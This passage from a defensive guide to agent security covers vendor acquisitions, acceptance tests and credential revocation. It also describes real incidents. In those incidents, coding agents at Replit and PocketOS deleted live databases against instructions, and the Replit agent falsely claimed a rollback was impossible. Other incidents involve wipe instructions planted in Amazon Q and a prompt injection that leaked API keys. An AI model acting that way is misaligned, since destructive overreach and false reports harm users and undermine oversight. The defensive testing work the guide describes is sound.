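Anthropic has advised security chiefs to extend their existing tools rather than add a whole new layer for agents. Rebholz, in *Your Existing Security Stack Wasn't Built for Agents*, calls this advice misguided and points out that Anthropic wants fewer obstacles to deploying agents. Rebholz complains that EDR vendors bought "firewalls" for language models, never integrated them properly, and now sell them as agent security. Those firewalls inspect prompts, but preventing unauthorised actions is more important.

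Rebholz writes that startups selling agent-specific products oversell their abilities even more than EDR vendors do, and that none is far enough along to cover everything. Customers complain that they would need five or six of them. Rebholz therefore recommends running a startup's product alongside existing tools until the large vendors catch up, which could take years.

Several large vendors have moved faster than that, mostly by buying specialists. Palo Alto Networks announced in February 2026 that it would buy Koi, a startup that secures coding agents and similar software on endpoints. It completed the purchase on 14 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). By August, Palo Alto Networks was promoting "Agentic Endpoint Security", which covers extensions, MCP servers and models that employees install themselves. The product can block a risky extension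 before installation, and the company advertises that it also limits what an agent does while running.

Palo Alto Networks also bought Portkey, a model gateway like PayPal's. It announced the deal on 30 April and had closed it by 4 June, according to Infobae's *La estadounidense Palo Alto Networks cierra la adquisición de Portkey* (2026).

Identity vendors have done the same. SailPoint (2026) completed its purchase of Entro Security on 29 June. Entro finds credentials in code and build systems and traces which program or agent uses each one. SailPoint was still selling Entro separately while working on the integration. Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* (2026) describes new features of SailPoint's own, announced in October, including software that monitors agents' actions and automatically reduces their permissions. SailPoint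 now says it can distinguish legitimate intent from malicious activity, a claim very close to Zenity's.

Network and endpoint vendors are competing for the same customers. In June, F5 launched a platform that finds agents and MCP calls by examining network traffic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the firewall maker Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August. CrowdStrike has added a switch that lets an administrator stop an agent and cut its network access, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Fiddler, which traces agents' reasoning and tool calls.

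Rebholz is right that buying a company is much quicker than integrating its product. Vanta agreed in November to buy the agent security firm Pillar and expects the integration to continue throughout 2027, Infosecurity Magazine reports. CrowdStrike plans to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for $43.9 billion, but doesn't expect to complete the deal before the second half of its 2028 financial year. Architects should plan on endpoint and network controls remaining separate products for a while, even if they hear that the two will soon be combined.

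### When a separate product is worth having

NIST AI 800-5, a report by Riggs and colleagues, helps with only one of the three questions. The report found that commenters wanted established principles adapted, and that they widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back adoption. These views support the case for new functions but have little bearing on whether to buy them separately, because a principle such as least privilege can be built into an old product or a new one.

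Rebholz says an agent security product should find every agent, flag risky settings, enforce detailed permissions, and block rogue activity in real time. Existing tools already do some of the first three. Microsoft Defender and Okta find many agents, and repositories, payment systems and delegated tokens can enforce permissions. Existing tools are most likely to lack the ability to block an action because of what happened earlier in a session.

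Companies that make agent platforms are adding some security controls themselves. Claude Code has a sandbox and hooks, and GitHub has a firewall for its cloud agent. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March and planned to add its testing tools to OpenAI's platform for building agents, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The magazine also reported that Anthropic agreed in October to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI software processes it.

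A platform's controls normally cover only its own agents. A company that uses Claude Code, Cursor and Salesforce's agents has to write the same rule in three systems and track the gaps in each. Zenity promises to enforce one policy across all of these, along with ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot and agents that a company builds on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. For a company with many kinds of agent, a single policy is a better reason to buy a separate product than any of the three premises. But the buyer has to check the promise for each agent, because the product may block a command in Claude Code and only record an action in a hosted service.

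A company can fill some gaps with open-source parts, for example by building an egress boundary from NGINX and firewall rules or by putting a gateway in front of its tools. This saves on licences, but the company has to write the rules, maintain the parts and respond when something breaks, so it suits companies that already have engineers to do this.

The analyst firm SACR expects the specialist functions to merge into broader endpoint platforms. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, which SACR prepared with help from vendors in that market, describes these functions as an extension of EDR, not a replacement. The 2026 acquisitions also suggest this, and F5 plans to fully integrate Zenity into its own platform.

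Standards may also determine which products survive. Wallsten and Lam warn that if NIST builds its guidance around one design for agent identity, every other vendor will have to adapt to it, and the firm behind that design will gain a lasting advantage. They consider this a greater risk than any single company dominating the market now. Both trends are reasons for buyers to prefer short contracts.

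Rebholz thinks the risk to customers is small because a customer is fine if an existing supplier buys the startup and can switch products if the startup fails. This leaves out the case where a competitor of the customer's main supplier buys the startup and stops selling the product separately. Palo Alto Networks promised to keep supporting existing and new Portkey customers, but another buyer might not.

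### The cost of one more privileged component

A security product for agents needs broad access. It may read prompts and documents, hold credentials for several services, or run with administrator rights on every laptop. Anyone who takes it over gets the same access. LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, shows how this can happen.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched the machine for cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and anything in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else.

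The first poisoned version, 1.82.7, had the malicious code inside the gateway program. The second also included a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the theft could happen even if no one launched the gateway.

LiteLLM's team believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the gateway's build process, and that attackers used stolen credentials to publish the packages directly. Schaumann (2026) reported the same apparent route on a public security mailing list the next day, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

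The compromise did not affect customers who ran the official container image, because the image specifies the exact version of each package. Some companies that had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk, since other software, including some agent frameworks and MCP servers, can install it automatically. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. It paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. On 30 March it published a clean version from a rebuilt release process. SACR lists a later breach at Mercor, which supplies people to train AI models, as a consequence of the compromise.

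The attack would have worked on a product from a large vendor too, so it doesn't show which vendor to buy from. Whichever product a company buys, it can pin the exact version and wait a day before installing a new one, except for urgent security fixes. Doing so would have avoided this attack. A rule allowing the gateway to connect only to approved model providers would have blocked the transfer to the attackers' address.

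The price comparison should also include the risk each option adds. In the invented figures below, both options hold credentials whose theft would cost the company $5 million. The new product adds a 0.5% yearly chance of that theft, while the extra feature adds 0.1% because the company already trusts the existing tool with much of the same access.

| Yearly figure | Agent-specific product | New feature in an existing tool |
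|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected losses from agents | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Licence and staff time | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Added risk of theft | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Net benefit | $15,000 | $45,000 |

In this example, the product prevents more losses but is still the worse purchase. If the existing tool's feature prevented only $30,000 of losses, its net benefit would drop to $5,000 and the product would be the better purchase. A company rarely knows these figures well, but even rough estimates show which of them could change the decision.

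### A buying procedure

1. List the rules that no current control can enforce. Leave out rules that a setting would enforce if someone turned it on. For each remaining rule, write down one action that the control must stop and a similar one that it must allow.
2. Ask present suppliers, including the agent platforms, to demonstrate the rule in the company's own environment. Find out which agents the feature covers, which licence it needs and whether it is still a preview. News of an acquisition doesn't answer any of this.
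3. Run the same tests on the existing supplier's feature and on the agent-specific product, with the same agents and permissions. Include plenty of ordinary work.
4. Check the target system after each test, because a product can display "blocked" when it has only raised an alert. Then disconnect the product and see whether actions go through unchecked.
5. Compare price, data access and ease of leaving. The price should include the time that staff spend writing rules and handling false alarms. Before signing, find out what the product will read and store, whether the company can export its rules and logs, and how to withdraw the product's credentials.

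Market awards and vendor surveys can't replace step 3. Zenity advertises that the analyst firm Gartner named it the company to beat in agent governance, but that judgement covered its customers and business model as well as its technology. SailPoint reports that 79% of enterprises run agents in production while only 2% have identity tools made for them. SailPoint sells such tools, and its figure doesn't show how many of the other 98% need one.

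Published comparisons, such as the GatewayBench test of MCP gateways, can help a buyer choose which products to try, but the buyer's own agents and settings will differ from those tested.

### A small firm with hosted assistants

Suppose an accounting firm with 40 employees uses Microsoft Copilot and connects ChatGPT to its document storage. It builds no agents and has no security staff.

| Rule | Control the firm already has | What is missing |
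|---|---|---|
| Staff connect only approved assistants to work accounts | Administrator approval for new OAuth grants | Nothing, once it is on |
| No assistant reads payroll files | Folder permissions | Nothing, if the permissions are right |
| No assistant sends email by itself | No permission to send | Nothing |
| No client data leaves in a web request during a chat | The assistant vendor's own filters | A check the firm controls |

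Only the last rule needs anything new. Zenity's researchers broke that rule by making ChatGPT put API keys in an image address. The firm can ask both assistant vendors whether it can switch off web access for staff who work with client files. If not, it can disconnect the client folders and let employees upload documents one at a time, which limits each leak to what is in that chat.

An agent-specific product would be worth testing only if it could block the web request. The firm could check this with a harmless document containing a planted instruction and a made-up key. If the product can only report the request afterwards, it wouldn't close the gap, and the firm would have given another company access to its clients' files. Most small firms in this position will do better to pay someone for an afternoon to correct the folder permissions. That could change if the firm starts using assistants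 from five or six vendors and can no longer keep track of their settings.

### A large company with its own agents

An insurer with 2,000 developers and 50 agents that process claims has a longer list of rules, but the first step removes many of them. A coding agent can't repeat the PocketOS deletion if no developer's laptop holds a production credential, so the rule against it needs better credential management, not a new product. Centrally managed settings in Claude Code and Cursor cover most of the limits on laptops.

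One of the remaining rules is that a claims agent may email doctors, garages and customers but must not send one customer's details to another. The insurer can cap the number of records an agent reads, but it can't write a fixed rule for every legitimate email. It wrote these agents itself, so it has three options: a semantic check in the shared wrapper around its tools, a feature from its current network supplier, or an agent-specific product.

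It tests each with 60 emails that break the rule and 600 that don't. These results are invented:

| Option | Bad emails reported as stopped, of 60 | Ordinary emails stopped, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the company's own wrapper | 41 | 12 |
| Present supplier's feature | 22 | 3 |
| Agent-specific product | 49 | 15 |

The mail server may show that the agent-specific product, which appears to perform best, raised its alert after some emails had gone out. If 12 of the 49 emails had already gone out, the product stopped only 37, fewer than the company's own wrapper did. The seller may be able to fix this by moving the check into the wrapper, and the insurer should then repeat the test.

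If the product still leads, the insurer has to decide whether a few more stopped emails justify giving another company access to medical details in claims. It can limit that access by running the product on its own servers, if the seller allows it, and by giving the product short-lived credentials. A one-year contract and a copy of the rules in the insurer's own repository would make it easier to leave if another vendor buys the seller.

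The case for the separate product would be stronger if most of the 50 agents ran on several vendors' platforms. The insurer couldn't put its own wrapper around those agents, and it would have to maintain a different set of controls on each platform.

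## Testing the controls and learning from incidents

Every control a company relies on is worth checking the way the insurer checked its mail server, including settings that have been in place for years. OpenAI recommends another review whenever an agent gains new tools, data or autonomy, or starts running somewhere new.

### Five acceptance tests

The tests run in order, because a failure in an early one makes the later results hard to interpret. They use a copy of the real setup, with made-up records and credentials that work nowhere else.

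#### 1. The intended layer refuses a forbidden action

In the parser example, the agent must never merge its own change. The tester writes a short script that uses the agent's credentials to try to merge a harmless change. A script is better than a prompt because a prompted model might not attempt the merge, and a missing control would then appear to work.

A protected branch and a token without merge rights both enforce the ban on merging. When both layers are on, a blocked merge doesn't show whether each one works. The tester therefore tries the merge three times: with both layers on, with a test token that has merge rights, and with the proper token on an unprotected copy of the branch. All three attempts should fail. The script should also open a draft pull request, which should succeed, because an expired token could make a merge fail even if neither layer worked.

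The evidence is a log entry for each refusal, with the time, the agent's identity and the rule that applied, and the branch's history to confirm that nothing changed. Limits on totals need a longer test, such as making small payments until the daily cap blocks one.

#### 2. The control fails closed

The tester switches off the policy server and repeats both the forbidden action and the permitted one, then does the same with the server set to respond too late and with it set to send a response the agent's software can't read. Hooks in coding agents have let commands through in cases like these. For a sandbox, the tester removes a required package and checks that commands no longer run.

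While the server is down, consequential actions should stop and someone should get an alert. Harmless reading can continue if the company decided that beforehand. When the server is back, the tester checks whether the agent's retries caused any actions to run twice.

This test should produce a record of when the outage started and ended, the refused calls, the alert and the state of the target system. If the policy server also writes the log, the log may have no entries for the outage, so the target's own records have to cover that period.

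#### 3. Planted instructions cause no completed effect

The tester adds an instruction to an otherwise useful document, asking the agent to send a made-up customer record to an address the company owns. The test passes if nothing arrives. The model may ignore the instruction, which is good but leaves the boundary untested, so the tester also sends the forbidden request by script.

A few clean runs are weak evidence that an agent will resist a planted instruction. If the agent obeys the instruction with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 14% and n = 20, that chance is about 5%, so 20 clean runs can only rule out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs, and the result applies only to the wording tested.

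The tester should also open a new session the next day, since some agents store memories that could carry the instruction over. The evidence is the document, the actions the agent attempted, the decision on each one, and the log of the receiving address. With these, a reviewer can tell whether a control blocked an action or the agent never attempted it.

#### 4. Another route to the same effect

For this test, the tester starts from the effect and lists every way to cause it: the approved tool, a shell command, a script, a scheduled job, a browser session, a second agent or a spare token. The company should decide in advance whether "caught" means blocked or just reported, and only blocking is good enough for effects it can't undo.

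OpenAI also wants tests of combinations, such as reading sensitive data and then sending a message outside the company.

The evidence has to come from outside the control being tested, because a gateway doesn't record actions that bypass it. Toyoda and colleagues used a separate kernel sensor to collect it. The target system's log also works, and companies usually already have one.

#### 5. Ordinary work continues

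In the last test, the company runs the controls against normal work, first in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, then with enforcement for a small group. A person sorts the blocks into correct and mistaken ones. The company also counts abandoned tasks, requests for exceptions and controls that staff have switched off.

Before it sees the test results, an organization should decide how many wrong blocks per user per day it will tolerate. OpenAI recommends telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what would justify an exception.

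If the company loosens a rule after this test, it has to repeat the first four tests. Most of those are scripts, so the company can run them after every update to the agent or its controls.

### Stopping a task and revoking its credentials

OpenAI treats stopping a task and revoking a credential as separate operations because neither achieves the other. Stopping a task ends the program that does the work, while revoking a credential signals other systems to refuse it.

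Suppose an agent starts a large export from a customer database, and a responder shuts the agent down. The export may continue because it runs inside the database service. The agent may also have passed a token to another service, which can keep using it. If the responder instead revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent can still change local files, use any other credentials it holds, and work through connections the target has already accepted.

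A rehearsal can show how large these gaps are. The responders give a test agent a long, harmless task and then try three things:

1. They stop the task only. From another machine, they try a copy of its token and note how long the token still works.
2. They restart the task and revoke the token only. They measure the time until the target first refuses a request, and list everything the agent can still do.
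3. They do both, then look for leftovers such as queued messages, scheduled jobs, helper agents and refresh tokens.

The rehearsal has to include each kind of credential in use. After attackers stole tokens from Drift, the sales chat agent, Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally. But according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each application.

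OpenAI suggests running drills for a compromised tool and for an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. For each agent in production, it wants a written record of who responds, how to stop unsafe work, and what has to happen before work resumes. It would allow automated responses only if they are limited and people have approved them beforehand.

Some damage, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, happens too fast for either operation to stop, so responders should also rehearse and time a restore from backup.

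### Logs that show what happened and on whose authority

| Log | What it contributes | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the text the agent read, its tool calls, approvals | What a command did after it started |
| Gateway | The tool call, the identity presented, the decision | Calls that took another route |
| Endpoint | Programs, files and connections on the machine | The purpose, and effects inside remote services |
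| Identity system | Who delegated which rights, and when a token began and ended | Who was really holding a copied token |
| Target service | The request it received and what changed | What led to the request |

Suppose an AI support agent emails one customer's details to another. The mail server's records show that the message was sent from the agent's account at 14:07. The identity log links the agent's token to a task that a support worker started at 14:01, and the gateway log shows a call at 14:05 that read a second customer's case. The harness log shows that the worker asked only about the first customer, and that the agent opened an attachment containing a planted instruction just before it read the second case. The endpoint log shows no unexpected programs, which makes a compromise of the machine less likely. The worker had authorised a reply, but not one that disclosed another customer's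 details.

Matching five logs by time alone is slow and can produce errors when the agent has several tasks running. Including a task identifier in every request makes the matching much easier. OpenAI recommends recording at least the person who started the work, the agent and task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and decisions, and the result.

Logs should be stored where the agent can't write to them, and the first acceptance test can include having the agent try to delete an entry. Storing full prompts and documents creates additional privacy duties, so OpenAI advises keeping references and decision data while limiting the content. For example, a company could keep a document's identifier for a year and its text for a month.

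An agent's explanation after the event is weaker evidence than any of these records, because a model can give a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason is the real cause. In two of the four incidents below, people asked the agent why it had deleted their data, and its answers became the best-known part of each incident.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

According to Salesloft, an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, and then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. This all happened on the vendor's side, where customers could not see it.

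Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential on 12 August and spent several days exploring. On 17 August, the intruder used a bulk export to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a little over three minutes. Cloudflare later reconstructed the theft from surviving logs. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the theft.

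The support cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers may paste into a ticket when they ask for help. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

Salesforce's logs were the best place to notice the intrusion. Cloudflare also searched its endpoint and network records, which helped it conclude that the intruder had not gone beyond Salesforce. The intruder first logged in more than four days before exporting the data, so revoking access during that time could have prevented the export. Revoking it faster after the export would not have brought the data back.

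A fixed rule allowing only known addresses might have stopped that login. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, and the intruder's address wasn't one of them. Cloudflare now recommends restricting such connections by address and giving each one only the access it needs. A cap on bulk exports would have been a useful second limit.

The damage may also have extended beyond the Salesforce accounts. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the intruder had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

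In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Salesloft's later summary of the investigation says the intruder used the company's GitHub access tokens but doesn't explain how the intruder obtained them.

### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that developers can add to their code editor. An outsider added instructions to its source code that told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped them in a public release. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the outsider used a build system token with overly broad permissions. AWS concluded that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that it had changed nothing in customers' systems.

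Amazon's repository and build system could have detected the change before release. Customers received a genuine product from its usual publisher, so a list of approved software would have let it through. If the instructions had worked, a sandbox could have protected files outside the project, and limited cloud credentials could have protected cloud resources. EDR might have raised an alert as the files were deleted.

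Amazon could have prevented the release by using a token with narrower permissions and requiring a second person to approve each change. A customer might have avoided it by delaying updates, as with the LiteLLM compromise, but the bulletin doesn't specify how long version 1.84.0 was available.

AWS revoked the token, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0. The withdrawn version stayed on machines where it was already installed, and AWS asked users to remove it. A drill for a compromised tool should therefore include finding every machine that has the affected version.

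The hacker gave reporters a partly different account. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports the hacker's claim that an ordinary proposal to change the code was enough to get in. SC Media repeats the hacker's statement that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning. A syntax error could be deliberate or a mistake, so the intent remains unclear. The bulletin also does not give the number of installations.

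### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted the live database. Replit hosts both the agent and the finished application. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in capitals eleven times, but the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and development and live use shared the same database.

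The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Replit ran the agent, so Lemkin's laptop and network had no part in the deletion. Someone could have seen or stopped it only at Replit's harness or database. Separate development and live databases would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent had no credential for the live one. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the two.

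Replit's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement. The agent can't modify the live database and reads its data from a read-only copy. However, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database can reach the live database when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. A customer should include this publishing route in the fourth acceptance test by deleting a column in a trial application.

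The cause of the deletion remains unknown. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" after receiving empty query results, but that wording comes from the agent's own replies. Both detailed accounts rely mostly on Lemkin.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces the Cursor agent's deletion of the PocketOS database as a single command sent directly to the API of Railway, the hosting company.

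An MCP gateway would not have recorded that command. Endpoint software could have recorded the agent reading the file that held the token and starting the program that sent the command. An egress proxy could have logged the connection to Railway, and one that decrypts traffic could have identified the request as a deletion.

Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its web dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both and that PocketOS got its data back. PocketOS had no recent backup left, so it depended on Railway for the recovery.

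The agent's reason is again uncertain. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who says the agent decided by itself to "fix" a problem by deleting the volume. Crane asked the agent to explain and got a long answer, but no independent evidence. The reported date also varies. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April, a day earlier than Zenity.

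### Comparing the four cases

| Incident | Best place to see it | What could have stopped it | Still unknown | Test to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesforce's logs | Address restriction, narrower access, export cap | How the intruder entered Salesloft's GitHub account | Use a test token from an unlisted address |
| Amazon Q | Amazon's repository and build system | Narrower build token, review before release | Whether the code was defective on purpose | Find and disable one version on every laptop |
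| Replit | Replit's harness and database | Separate databases with separate credentials | Why the agent deleted the data | Restore the data without the agent's help |
| PocketOS | The laptop and Railway's interface | Hidden token file, narrower token, delayed deletion | Why the agent chose deletion | Delete test data by every available route |

Nobody reran these incidents with the missing control in place, so the third column is an inference. It is strongest for Replit, because the agent couldn't have changed a live database without a credential for it. It is weaker for Drift, because an intruder inside the vendor's systems might have found a way to send requests from an approved address.

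Four cases aren't enough to rank the layers or estimate how often agents cause harm. They became public because the damage was large, the company was well known or the agent's replies made a good story. A sandbox that stops a deletion rarely makes the news. Much of the information also comes from the companies involved, which have reasons to emphasise some failures over others.

In all four cases, a credential or an agent had more access than its job required. That is a good reason to check permissions, but investigators looking back at an incident would almost always find excess access, because nobody can delete or copy data without some form of access. To learn whether excess permission predicts harm, researchers would also need to count the agents with excess permission that never caused an incident.

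A single incident can still disprove a general assumption. The PocketOS case showed that having backups is not always enough, and Lemkin's freeze showed that a clear instruction does not always limit an agent. A company that relies on either assumption can test it on a copy of its own system without waiting for more incidents.
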